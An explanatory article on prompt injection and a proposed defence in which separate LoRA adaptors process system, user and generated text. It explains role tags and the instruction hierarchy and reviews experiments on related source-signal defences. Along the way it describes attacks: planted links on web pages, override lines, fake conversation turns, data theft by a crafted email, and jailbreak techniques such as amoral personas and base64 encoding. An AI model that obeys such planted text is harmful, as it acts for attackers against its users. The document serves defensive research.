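# Separate adaptors for system, user and generated text as a defence against prompt injection

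## Prompt injection and how models mark who is speaking

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attack succeeds when the model obeys text from a source with little or no authority, such as a web page, as if it came from a source with more, such as the application's developer or user. This is possible because the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, fetched documents and its own earlier output as one stream of text. Providers label the parts of that stream and train their models to respect the labels, but the training works imperfectly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) called prompt injection "a hard, open problem".

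One proposed remedy is for the serving software (the programs that run the model and feed it text) to process each kind of text with its own adaptor, a small set of trained weights. To judge that idea, readers need to know how the stream is assembled, what the labels do, and which part of a network an adaptor changes.

### One web page, one sequence

Suppose a developer builds an assistant that summarises web pages. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the application places before all other text, telling the model to use three sentences. A user asks for a summary of a page about growing tomatoes. The model cannot open the page itself, so it writes a message naming a tool, here a web browser, and the address to fetch. The application runs the browser and appends the result to the model's input. In the middle of the gardening advice, a sentence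 tells language models to include in their reply a link labelled "Read more", which leads to an address chosen by the site's owner. This sentence is adapted from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, which gives the correct response as leaving the link out.

The application now holds four segments, each a stretch of text from a single source: the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own call to the browser, and the page. It joins them end to end. A tokeniser cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses this list of numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

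The model has only its weights and the string of tokens to go on. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that if someone deletes a turn from the string, the model has no record that the exchange took place. The user's request for a summary and the site owner's request for a link are both polite English instructions, a few hundred tokens apart in the same string.

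### Role tags

When an application joins the segments, it inserts a role tag before each one. The tag is a special token, or a short run of them, that marks where the segment begins and names its source, which is called the segment's role. Another tag marks the end. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* gives a complete early example, a single string with a system segment that describes the assistant, a user segment that asks who founded Microsoft, and an opening assistant tag with nothing after it. The model then generates the assistant's segment, and the software stops it when the closing tag appears.

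OpenAI now distinguishes five roles. "System" is for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for messages from whoever built the application, "user" for the end user's input, "assistant" for the model's output, and "tool" for whatever a program returns. (Most other writers use "system prompt" for the developer's instructions too.) Reasoning models have another role for the reasoning they write before answering. The application assigns the role, never the model. OpenAI also lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model did not write, so even a genuine tag shows only how the application labelled the text.

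An outsider normally cannot type a real tag. Each tag has its own reserved entry in the vocabulary, and the serving software uses that entry only when it assembles the conversation. If someone types the same characters into a chat box or plants them in a web page, the software treats them as ordinary text. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the typed version becomes three plain tokens (an angle bracket, a word and another angle bracket), whereas the real tag is one special token. People who run an open model on their own machine can insert whatever tags they like, and careless software can convert typed tags into real ones. But forging a tag is unlikely to work against a well-built commercial service.

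Even a genuine tag is just another token in the input, and it enters the network as a vector like any other. Nothing in the architecture makes text after a tool tag less able to steer the output than text after a user tag, so the model has to learn that difference. OpenAI warns that its open gpt-oss models will not work correctly without the tag format it designed for them, as one would expect if the models learned the convention in training.

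Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which an application pastes an attacker's input into a database query and the input runs as part of it. The fix was to send the query and the data separately, so that data can never run as code. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, correctly observes that language models have no equivalent boundary. Tags do mark the developer's orders off from material to be summarised, although nothing forces the model to act on that distinction, so Rijo goes too far in writing that nothing in the token sequence marks it. Other cues compete with the tags, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh them.

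### From a typing habit to a security boundary

Ye and colleagues trace roles to a trick for getting GPT-3 to answer questions. Nobody designed roles as a security measure. In 2020, GPT-3 might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because it merely continued the text it was given and a worksheet is a plausible continuation. People therefore typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The model's training data included plenty of dialogue, where an answer follows a question. With ChatGPT, in 2022, the typed labels became tags that software inserted and users could no longer change. The tool role was introduced to hold the results of simple function calls, and later became the channel for everything that an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) reads from the outside world.

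In Rijo's chronology, the company Preamble privately reported the attack to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside publicly showed that a line telling a model to ignore its previous directions could subvert a translation prompt, and the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection". In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that instructions planted in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never interacted with.

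In early defences, developers put quotation marks or other delimiters around untrusted text and told the model to treat everything inside as data. When OpenAI's training materials recommended this, Willison produced an attack that defeated it and said there were effectively infinite others. Such delimiters are weaker than role tags, if only because the attacker can type them too. OpenAI still advises developers to wrap untrusted text, preferably in a dedicated block or a structured format. Formats such as JSON rewrite certain characters in the text so that it cannot close the wrapper early.

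In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains the model to rank the developer's rule above the user's request, and both above third-party text. A month later the company published its first Model Spec, and Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, singled out its rule that developer messages take precedence over conflicting user messages as plainly relevant to prompt injection. The October 2025 edition has more levels. The document's own fixed rules come first, followed by system, developer and user messages, and then by defaults that context alone can override. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages come last and have no authority unless an instruction from a higher level gives them some. Under these rules, the sentence planted on the tomato page counts only as information about the page.

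That ladder is a target for training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company's production models do not yet fully match it. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository, and an application later fetches them on behalf of someone else, who is usually the victim. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses both terms in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. OpenAI describes prompt injection as the work of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which leaves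 only the indirect kind. A definition that includes both kinds is more useful for comparing defences, since a system prompt needs protection from users as well as from web pages.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its guardrails, the restrictions that its developer or training places on what it may do. Willison (2024) complained that people keep calling this "prompt injection". By his test, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text, and *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes this test with approval. The categories still overlap, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats jailbreaking as a possible goal of prompt injection.

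A defence based on the source of text is relevant to jailbreaks that use impersonation, in which the user writes a passage that imitates a system prompt, or a fake history in which the assistant has already complied. Ye and colleagues count these as injections. Other jailbreaks impersonate no one. NIST's catalogue includes asking the model to play an amoral character, encoding the request in base64 (a scheme for writing data as letters and digits), translating it into a language that safety training barely covered, and building up to it over a series of innocent-looking turns. All of this text comes from the user and the tag correctly labels it as the user's, so a clearer signal of who is speaking has no error to correct.

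### What each side controls

NIST distinguishes query access from resource control. An attacker with query access can send messages to the model, which is enough for direct injection. Indirect injection requires resource control, the ability to alter material that the model will later read. In both cases the attacker can write any text and hide it from human readers, for example in white text on a white background or in the comments of a page's source code. The attacker does not choose the role tags, the system prompt or the model's weights. Some attackers poison training data or tamper with weights, but defences against prompt injection are not designed to stop those attacks.

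Attackers also differ in what they know and how often they can try. One may have a full copy of the model's weights, while another sees only its replies. This difference matters less than it seems to, because attack strings optimised on an open model sometimes work on closed ones. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list a separate adversary who sends many queries and uses the responses to refine the attack. An attacker who keeps refining against a particular defence until something works is carrying out an adaptive attack, which is a much harder test than a fixed list of known tricks.

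The developer writes the system prompt, decides which tools the model may call and with what permissions, and chooses how to wrap outside text. The model's provider controls the tags, the serving software and the training. A developer who runs an open model controls all of these. Adding adaptors inside the network requires that level of control or the provider's cooperation.

A prompt injection succeeds when the model does what the attacker wanted, which can be undramatic. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant helping a user find an apartment recommends the wrong one because the listing contained an injection. In another, an agent told to deal with the overnight email sends the user's bank statements to a stranger. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in June 2025, let an attacker extract data by sending a single crafted email, without the victim clicking on anything.

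Researchers need a more precise criterion for a successful attack. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page while a file of secrets was on its machine, and they counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet such a criterion. Rates from different studies are hard to compare, since it is easier to make an agent add a stray link than upload a file. A low rate also proves little by itself, because an assistant that ignored the tomato page altogether would never add the link but would be useless. The assistant has to take in everything on the page, including the planted sentence, without acting on any of it.

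### Attention, training and LoRA

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute a correction for each token, then adds it to that token's vector. This running sum is called the token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's vector.

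Part of each layer works on one token at a time. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

*a*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), output for token *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

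Here *d* is the length of a key. Roughly, a token's key determines which later tokens draw on it, and its value is the information they take from it.

When the assistant writes its summary of the tomato page, attention compares each new token's query with the keys of the user's request and the keys of the planted sentence in the same way. A tool tag can change this only indirectly. The page's tokens have to attend to the tag and carry some trace of it in their residual streams, and later computation has to use that trace to stop the model from complying with the planted sentence. The trace has to come from the opening tag, because tokens cannot attend to later ones and so a closing tag cannot alter the vectors of the text before it.

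Developers first set a model's weights by pretraining it on a large body of text, then fine-tune it by adjusting the weights further on a narrower task. Work on prompt injection repeatedly uses three fine-tuning methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply a conversation with a good reply and adjust the weights to make that reply more probable, token by token. They usually score only the model's own segments, so, as Ye and colleagues note, user and tool text affects the result only through attention. Preference optimisation uses two replies to the same input, for instance a summary without the link and one with it, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse. Developers use a reference copy of the original model to limit how far the trained model departs from it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores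 them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more probable.

All three methods reward the model's reply, regardless of how the model arrived at it. A model that leaves out the link gets the same reward whether it relied on the tool tag or on the tell-tale phrase "to language models".

Adjusting every weight in a large model is expensive. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method and the usual way to make an adaptor. Take a weight matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices beside it: *B*, with *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *n* columns. The layer then uses

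*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 it has about 16.8 million entries, while *B* and *A* with *r* = 16 have 131,072 between them, less than one per cent as many. *B* normally starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. The price of thinness is that the correction can push the layer's output in at most *r* independent directions.

For an input vector *x*, the layer's output is *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*). An engineer can add *BA* to *W* permanently, or keep them separate and have the software add the second term for some tokens and not others.

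## The proposal: one adaptor for each segment, trained by reinforcement learning

A LoRA adaptor normally acts on every token the model processes. The proposal is to train separate adaptors for the system prompt, the user's messages and the text that the model generates, and have the serving software switch between them as the source of the text changes. Developers would then use reinforcement learning to make the model obey an instruction in one kind of segment and treat the same words in another as something to read, quote or summarise. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole scheme, though one defence from August 2026 comes fairly close. Engineers have built most of the parts for other purposes, such as handling images and cutting the cost of serving.

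### What an adaptor does to a segment

When the software assembles the input, it attaches to each token *i* a label *r*(*i*), which is "system", "user" or "generated". Each adapted layer then computes

*h*ᵢ = *W* *x*ᵢ + *B*ᵣ₍ᵢ₎ *A*ᵣ₍ᵢ₎ *x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the token's vector as it enters a weight matrix, and *h*ᵢ is the result. All tokens share the frozen matrix *W*. The thin matrices *A* and *B* come in three pairs, and a token passes only through the pair for its own segment. (Other designs add a role vector to each token or rotate its embedding, as *Heads of Security* (2026) summarises.)

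Suppose the word "translate" occurs both in the system prompt and in the user's message. In most current models, both occurrences enter the first layer as the same vector *x*. Without adaptors, that layer gives them the same value and, apart from an adjustment for position, the same key. With adaptors on the key matrix, the two keys differ by

(*B*ₛ*A*ₛ − *B*ᵤ*A*ᵤ) *x*

where *s* stands for system and *u* for user. The values differ in the same way. Unlike a role tag, the adaptor changes the word's own key and value directly, without relying on attention. In later layers the two tokens start from vectors that already differ, so the gap can grow.

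Tokens that the model generates pick up this difference through attention. When the layer compares the query *q*ₜ of a generated token with the key of a user token *j*, the user adaptor's direct contribution to the score is

*q*ₜ · (*B*ᵤ*A*ᵤ*x*ⱼ) / √*d*

If this amount is negative, the generated token attends less to that part of the user's message. The adaptor on the value matrix changes the information the generated token receives from the text it attends to. Reducing attention would be a crude defence for an assistant that has to read the whole page. A changed value can carry the full content of a planted sentence plus an extra component, which later layers could learn to treat as a sign that the sentence is quoted text.

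The adaptor for generated text changes the queries of the tokens that the model writes, and so changes how strongly those tokens respond to what the other two adaptors add. The three labels have no effect before training because *B* starts at zero.

*InternLM-XComposer2* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula to separate images from text. An image encoder turns each image into a run of vectors, which sit in the sequence beside the text. Text tokens go through *W* alone, while image tokens get an added LoRA of rank 256 on every linear layer of a 7-billion-weight language model. The team designed this method, called Partial LoRA, to teach the model about images without disturbing what it already knew about language, and they kept the language model frozen in the first stage of training. The finished system outscored GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, two leading commercial models of the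 time, on six benchmarks. Those scores reflect the training data and the image encoder as well as the adaptor, but they show that a model can work well when different tokens in one sequence pass through different weights. The successor, *InternLM-XComposer-2.5* (2024), kept Partial LoRA at the same rank.

A more direct comparison suggests that such an adaptor may have less effect when its segment is short. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) compared an adaptor confined to image tokens with an ordinary LoRA on all tokens. On one image-heavy benchmark, the confined adaptor matched or slightly beat the ordinary one when image tokens outnumbered text tokens by four or five to one, but fell behind when the ratio was two or three to one. The confined adaptor also changed fewer attention heads, so the ratio may not fully explain the difference. Still, an adaptor for a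 fifty-token system prompt in front of a long document would act on only a small share of the tokens.

### Why the attacker cannot choose the adaptor

Because the software joins the segments and appends each generated token, it can record the source of every token in a second list, *r*, of the same length as the list of tokens. If an attacker fills the user's message with a perfect imitation of a system prompt, every token of the imitation will still be labelled "user". This is an advantage over tags alone, since the labels would remain correct even if careless software converted typed characters into a genuine role tag.

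The protection depends on a fixed rule for assigning labels. *MoLora* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) describes two ways of choosing an adaptor for each token, both using the formula above. In models whose vocabulary reserves separate ranges for text and images, the adaptor can be chosen by the token's number. Otherwise, a small trained network called a router chooses it based on the token's vector. With such a router and four adaptors for different kinds of reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-8B, a model nearly five times larger, on four benchmarks. The margin was 14% on school mathematics and about 2% on graduate-level science. The adaptors had extra training in reasoning, which may account for much of the gain. Choosing by content makes sense for solving equations, but as a security measure it would let attackers control the choice through the text they write.

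In tests of a related design, adaptor selection withstood hostile text. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses a secret key to select the adaptor for an entire request and so control access to private data. All 3,922 test prompts reached the intended adaptor. They were unseen in training and included jailbreak templates, corrupted keys and genuine keys inserted by an attacker. The tests did not cover how the model behaves after the adaptor is selected.

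The attacker also has some influence over how strongly an adaptor acts, because the correction *BAx* depends on *x*. With a rank of 16, the correction responds to only 16 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. An attacker who had the weights could in principle search for wording whose vectors have very small components in those directions. The tokens would be labelled correctly, but the adaptor would barely change them. Developers could reduce this risk by adding a trained constant vector to the correction, which would mark every token regardless of its content.

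The choice of labels limits the defence in two ways. First, a system with only three adaptors has no proper label for a web page. If the software labels fetched text "user", the sentence planted on the tomato page gets the user's authority, so a defence against indirect injection needs a fourth adaptor for tool results. Second, the label records which source emitted a token, so when the assistant repeats the planted sentence in its own reasoning, the copy is labelled "generated", and only training can keep the model from following it.

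### Size and speed

An example model has 8 billion weights, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers. Rank-16 adaptors are added to the four attention matrices in each layer, which produce the queries, keys, values and combined output. If all four matrices are square, the adaptor for one matrix has 131,072 weights, as before. A full adaptor, covering four matrices in each of 32 layers, has about 16.8 million weights. Three full adaptors have about 50 million, or 0.6% of the model, and take up roughly 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. A fourth for tool text would raise the total to 67 million weights. Each token passes through only one adaptor, so the extra arithmetic per token is about 0.2%.

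Switching adaptors within a sequence need not be slow either. One of Shah and Wagle's tests used 2,048 tokens of four interleaved kinds, each kind with its own adaptor. Software that allows only one adaptor per sequence needed four passes and took 5.88 milliseconds, while software that assigns adaptors token by token took 1.43 milliseconds in a single pass. Conversation segments are simpler to handle because each is an unbroken run of tokens. The software can process the system prompt with one adaptor, store the resulting keys and values, and continue with another adaptor for the user's message.

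Switching adaptors usually takes a lot of computation because of that store, known as the key-value cache. If an ordinary LoRA is switched on mid-conversation, the software has to recompute the keys and values for all the earlier tokens, because the LoRA would have made them different. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by adapting only the tokens from a chosen point onwards and leaving everything before it as the base model had computed it. The IBM team wanted to call up small specialist skills during a conversation, such as checking whether a set of documents contains the answer to a question. Their adaptors generated output two to seven times faster than ordinary LoRA after a 250-token prompt, and for most models more than twenty times faster after the longest prompts.

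Activated LoRA is in effect the proposal's generated-text adaptor used on its own. Across seven tasks and four models, its accuracy averaged 0.6 percentage points below that of ordinary LoRA, a difference well within the noise. Individual results varied much more, and on one Hindi task with Llama 3.1 8B, activated LoRA scored 35% and ordinary LoRA 86%. Greenewald and colleagues sometimes needed a higher rank for activated LoRA than for ordinary LoRA. They attribute this to ordinary LoRA's ability to adapt the keys and values of the earlier text to suit later queries, whereas activated LoRA has to use them unchanged. The segment scheme would restore this ability, since its system and user adaptors act on the earlier text.

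Much of the software already exists. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) notes that Activated LoRA is now part of PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training adaptors, and describes a version for the serving program vLLM. That version includes the adaptor's identity when it indexes cached text that the adaptor has processed. A segment scheme would have to index its cache by label as well. Otherwise the software might reuse keys and values computed for system text when identical words come from a user.

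### What the model would be rewarded for

*Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, described an early form of the idea. It proposed a model with two encoders, which are stacks of layers that process text without generating any. One would process the trusted prompt and the other the untrusted input. A decoder would generate the output, using separate attention heads for each encoder. During training, developers would reward the model for following instructions in the prompt and penalise it for following any in the input or in its own output.

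In the post's example, the prompt is an instruction to translate the input into French. The input begins with an order to translate it into Russian, followed by a sentence about a fox. The correct reply is a French translation of the whole input, including the order. The example is a good test because a model that skips suspicious sentences fails it too. Developers can also produce such examples in bulk and grade many of them with a program that detects the language of the reply.

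Adaptors could be added to an existing model, while two encoders would require a new kind of model. The adaptor proposal appeared in 2026, in online discussion of Ye and colleagues' findings on role confusion. The serving software would handle the tags and send the tokens inside each tag through their own LoRA, or through their own experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Developers could then train the model not to obey instructions in tool text without making it worse at following instructions in general.

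For example, the reward could be +1 when the reply carries out the instruction it should follow, −1 when it carries out the conflicting one, and 0 when it does neither. Under GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the model writes several replies to the same conversation, and each reply's influence on the weights depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. Suppose three of four replies are correctly in French and one is in Russian. The average reward is 0.5, so each French reply counts for +0.5 and the Russian one for −1.5, before any rescaling.

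If the instruction the model should disregard in these conflicts always sounds like an attack, the model can earn full reward by recognising the tone instead of using the adaptor. Developers can discourage this shortcut by swapping the two instructions between segments in half of the conversations, so that obeying the same words earns a reward in one segment and a penalty in the other. They also need plenty of conversations in which the user's request conflicts with nothing and the model should carry it out. Otherwise, ignoring users would be a good way to avoid penalties.

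Generated text is harder to handle. Penalising the model for obeying anything in its own output would stop it from acting on a planted sentence that it had copied, but the LessWrong post conceded that this might also harm step-by-step reasoning, in which a model acts on what it has just written. The post accepted this drawback because it proposed using the model only to scan untrusted text for attacks. The drawback would be unacceptable in a general assistant that reasons before it answers. It would be better to penalise the model only when it acts on an instruction copied from a less trusted segment, though a grader would then have to trace where the instruction came from.

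Even with a well-designed reward, the model learns less from training as it improves. The LessWrong post argued that there is a huge difference in security between 99.99% and 100%, because an attacker searches for the remaining 0.01%, while the model learns only from failures during training. If a model trained with GRPO obeys the wrong instruction once in 10,000 replies, with the failures spread evenly, and it writes a group of eight replies to each conversation, only about one group in 1,250 contains a failure. In all the other groups the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them. Developers can search for failures and add them to the training data, but according to the post, there is no apparent way to reach 100% by training.

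The post concluded that designers should supply the source of each token directly, so that the network need not infer it from tags. It also acknowledged that this guarantees only that the label is correct. Adaptors have the same limitation, because the model's response to *r*(*i*) is learned and can fail even when the software sets *r*(*i*) correctly for every token.

### How the reward reaches the user adaptor

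The user adaptor learns from a reward that depends on the reply, even though it never acts on the reply's tokens, because the reply depends on keys and values that the adaptor helped to produce.

Besides the reward, the update depends on how each weight affects the probability of the reply's tokens. Write *θ*ᵤ for the weights of the user adaptor and *p*(*y*ₜ) for the probability of the reply's token *t*. Then

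∂ log *p*(*y*ₜ) / ∂*θ*ᵤ = Σⱼ [ (∂ log *p*(*y*ₜ) / ∂*k*ⱼ) · (∂*k*ⱼ / ∂*θ*ᵤ) + (∂ log *p*(*y*ₜ) / ∂*v*ⱼ) · (∂*v*ⱼ / ∂*θ*ᵤ) ]

with the sum taken over the tokens *j* of the input and over every layer. Each product has two factors. One measures how the reply would change if the stored key or value changed, and the other how that key or value would change if the adaptor's weights did. Terms for a system prompt that comes before the user's message are zero, because the user adaptor cannot affect earlier tokens. If a different key for the word "Russian" in the user's message would have made a penalised reply less likely, the update shifts the adaptor in that direction. The system adaptor learns by the same route, and *W* stays put.

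Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, showed that this route can carry a strong training signal. They applied adaptors only to the prompt tokens and trained them with GRPO on the generated answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, prompt-only LoRA raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 25% to around 60%, depending on the rank. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 13.5% to between 41% and 46%. On the harder MATH benchmark, none of the prompt-only adaptors raised the Llama model's score, although most ordinary adaptors also failed to. Across all the reinforcement-learning tests, prompt-only adaptors scored two points lower than ordinary ones on average, a small but statistically significant gap.

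Lanpouthakoun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, to train adaptors to write texts of a requested length. Prompt-only LoRA performed about as well as ordinary LoRA at all lengths tested, up to 20,000 tokens. They had expected the influence of a prompt-only adaptor to fade as the reply grew longer, which would be a serious weakness in a defence. A different type of adaptor, which edits the residual stream directly, failed to control length and often wrote until it reached the limit.

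*PreFT* aimed to serve many customers' personal adaptors efficiently, and it nearly doubled output per second with 512 adaptors on Llama 3.1 70B. That speedup matters less here, since all users would share the same three or four adaptors. A bigger difference is that the *PreFT* adaptor did the same job across the whole prompt. In the segment scheme, the reward has to make the system and user adaptors behave differently, and nobody has shown how readily it would do so.

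### The nearest published tests

Two defences published in 2026 switch an adaptor on and off within a single request. *RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its adaptor on while the model writes an analysis of possible injections, then turns it off while the unmodified model answers with that analysis in its context. The adaptor sits only at the top of the network, so turning it off leaves the key-value cache valid. However, the switch depends on the stage of the work, so the user's text and the attacker's pass through the same adaptor during the analysis.

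*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) is much closer to the proposal because it switches its adaptor on according to the source of the text. Penman trained the adaptor to mean "do not execute instructions in this span" and had the serving software apply it only to untrusted passages. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed frozen. A small network at the input to every layer except the first adds a correction to the residual streams of the tokens in those passages. Together these networks have 49 million weights, about as many as the three LoRAs in the example above. Generated tokens never pass through the networks and are affected only through the keys and values of the untrusted text.

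The training was supervised. For a passage with a planted instruction, the target was the frozen model's reply to the same passage without the instruction. For a clean passage, it was the frozen model's normal reply, so that the mark would change nothing when there was no attack. Other examples required the model to quote the marked text exactly, to keep the text readable.

One of the benchmarks, SEP, hides a harmless extra question in a passage. The model should ignore the question there but answer it when it appears among the trusted instructions. The adaptor raised the separation score, which measures how reliably the model ignores the hidden question, from 24% to 99%. The model still answered the trusted question 93% of the time, as often as before. Penman also used the same data to train ordinary LoRAs, which acted on every token. Their separation scores were almost as high when the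 untrusted passage was marked, but the models answered the trusted question only 68% of the time with special tokens as markers and 80% with delimiters. They had learned to ignore extra questions in general. These results are the best evidence so far that developers can stop a model from obeying one segment without making it less obedient to the others, which is the proposal's main attraction. SEP resembles Penman's training data, but the adaptor also did well on less familiar attacks. On AgentDojo, which plants attacks in an agent's tool results, it cut the attack success rate from 12.8% to zero.

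The form of the correction mattered less than where it acted. A plain low-rank correction with 2.1 million weights, applied to the same marked text, did about as well as the larger adaptor on nearly every benchmark. The exception was a set of human-written attacks on access-control prompts, where it let through 10.1% and the larger adaptor let through 6.4%. The similar results are encouraging for a scheme built on LoRA, which is also low-rank. The defence was far weaker against an attacker who has the weights. An automated search for attack strings succeeded on 72% of 50 items, and on 14% after Penman had trained the adaptor against such attacks.

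Penman's adaptor also had a simpler rule to learn than the proposed adaptors would. It marks one kind of text, and the model should never follow instructions in that text. This rule would not suit a user adaptor, because most user requests are legitimate. The model should follow the user's instructions except where they conflict with the system prompt, so the right response to a marked sentence depends on the system prompt as well. Reinforcement learning would have to teach that dependence, which was not part of Penman's supervised experiment.

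## The case for building the source of text into the network

One explanation for why prompt injection persists is that the model has to infer where much of its text came from. The serving software has this information for every token but passes it on only as a few role tags. On this view, the network should instead receive a source signal (anything that indicates which segment a token belongs to) on every token, and preferably at every layer. Segment-specific adaptors are one way to provide that signal. Several groups have built and tested source signals, and although most of their designs are simpler than a set of adaptors, their results are the closest available evidence of how the adaptors would perform.

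### Known to the software, guessed by the model

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a word enters an ordinary transformer as the same vector whoever wrote it. The model therefore has to learn to infer from context whether a token belongs to an instruction or to material for processing, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can cause errors. A network that received the source as an input would not need to make this inference.

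Role tags identify the source of text, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that only a few tokens carry this information, so its influence is likely to weaken over a long input such as a novel. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspect that even a mark on every token will weaken as it passes through the layers if the network receives it only at the input. They compare this with word order. Early transformers added each token's position once, at the input, while many recent ones feed it into attention at every layer, which has improved their performance. The comparison is a good one, because the software has an exact record of both position and source. Few designers would want a model to rely on inferring word order from grammar, even though it could probably infer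 a fair amount that way.

Penman compares a source signal to the NX bit, which marks a stretch of memory as data that a processor must never run as a program. The comparison overstates the protection a signal gives, because a processor will not execute flagged memory whatever it contains, whereas a network's response to a mark is learned. Supporters of built-in signals can accept this and still argue that it should be easier for a network to learn to respect an explicit mark than to infer where the text came from and then respect that. In outline, a simple test would be to train two models on the same data, give only one of them the signal, and compare the results.

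### The SEP benchmark

Many of these comparisons use SEP ("Should it be Executed or Processed?"), the benchmark of hidden extra questions on which Penman tested overlays. It measures role separation, a model's ability to treat the same words differently depending on which segment they are in. Each of its 9,160 items has an instruction, a passage, an unrelated extra request called the probe, and a "witness", a word that should appear in the reply only if the model has carried out the probe. For example, if the task is to summarise a passage about tomatoes, the probe might ask which household pet meows, with "cat" as the witness. Testers run the model twice, once with the probe in the instruction and once with it in the passage.

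Let *n* be the number of items and *N* the number on which the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction. Let *M* be the number of those *N* items on which the witness stays out of the reply when the probe is in the passage. The two scores are

utility *U* = *N* / *n*, separation *S* = *M* / *N*

The separation score *S* can mislead on its own because it ignores items where the model failed to answer the legitimate question. Multiplying *S* by the utility *U* gives *M* / *n*, the share of all items on which the model both answered the legitimate question and ignored the planted instruction. In one of Penman's trials, a LoRA trained by preference optimisation to reject planted instructions had a separation score of 95.4% but a utility of 14.7%. It did both correctly on 14% of items, compared with 22% for the unprotected model.

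The published grader also matches the witness inside longer words, so it wrongly counts "cat" as present in any reply that contains "indicates". Penman's corrected version raised the finished defence's separation score only from 97.2% to 98.8%. A more serious limit is that the probes are harmless requests, so a model can score well on SEP and still be vulnerable to a skilled attack.

### Marking each token once, at the input

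The simplest source signal is a vector. Wu and colleagues gave each of four segments (system, user, data and output) one learned vector, and added it to every token of that segment before the first layer:

*x*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ + *s*ᵣ₍ᵢ₎

Here *e*ᵢ is the token's usual vector and *s*ᵣ₍ᵢ₎ is the vector for its segment. In a model that uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, the segment vectors add 16,384 weights. The team trained these together with the rest of the model by supervised fine-tuning.

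Their first benchmark, Structured Query, tested Llama-2-13B after training on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The attacks try to make the model write "hacked", and robust accuracy is the share of replies that leave the word out. Against indirect injection, robust accuracy averaged 50.6% with special delimiter tokens and 66.4% with segment vectors, a gain of 15.75 points. More than half of the gain came from one attack, in which the document contains a fake answer to the user's request followed by a new instruction, as if the next turn had begun. Robust accuracy against that attack rose from 7% to 40%. Because the attack imitates a change of speaker, one would expect a source signal to help most against it.

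The gain shrank when the training data already contained attacks. Delimiters alone then reached 99.2% against attacks like those in training, which left almost no room for the vectors to improve the result. But when Wu and colleagues put the attack text at both the start and end of the document, an arrangement not in the training data, the vectors raised robust accuracy from 82.9% to 90.3%.

The second benchmark, Instruction Hierarchy, tested Llama-3-8B against more kinds of attack, including direct injection and attempts to extract the system prompt. Average robustness rose by up to 18.68 points. The gain again depended on the training data. Against indirect injection, the vectors raised robust accuracy from 50.2% to 74.6% in a model trained on ordinary chat, but only from 77.5% to 82.6% in one trained to rank instructions. A source signal seems to partly replace examples of attacks, so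 its benefits and those of better training data do not simply add up.

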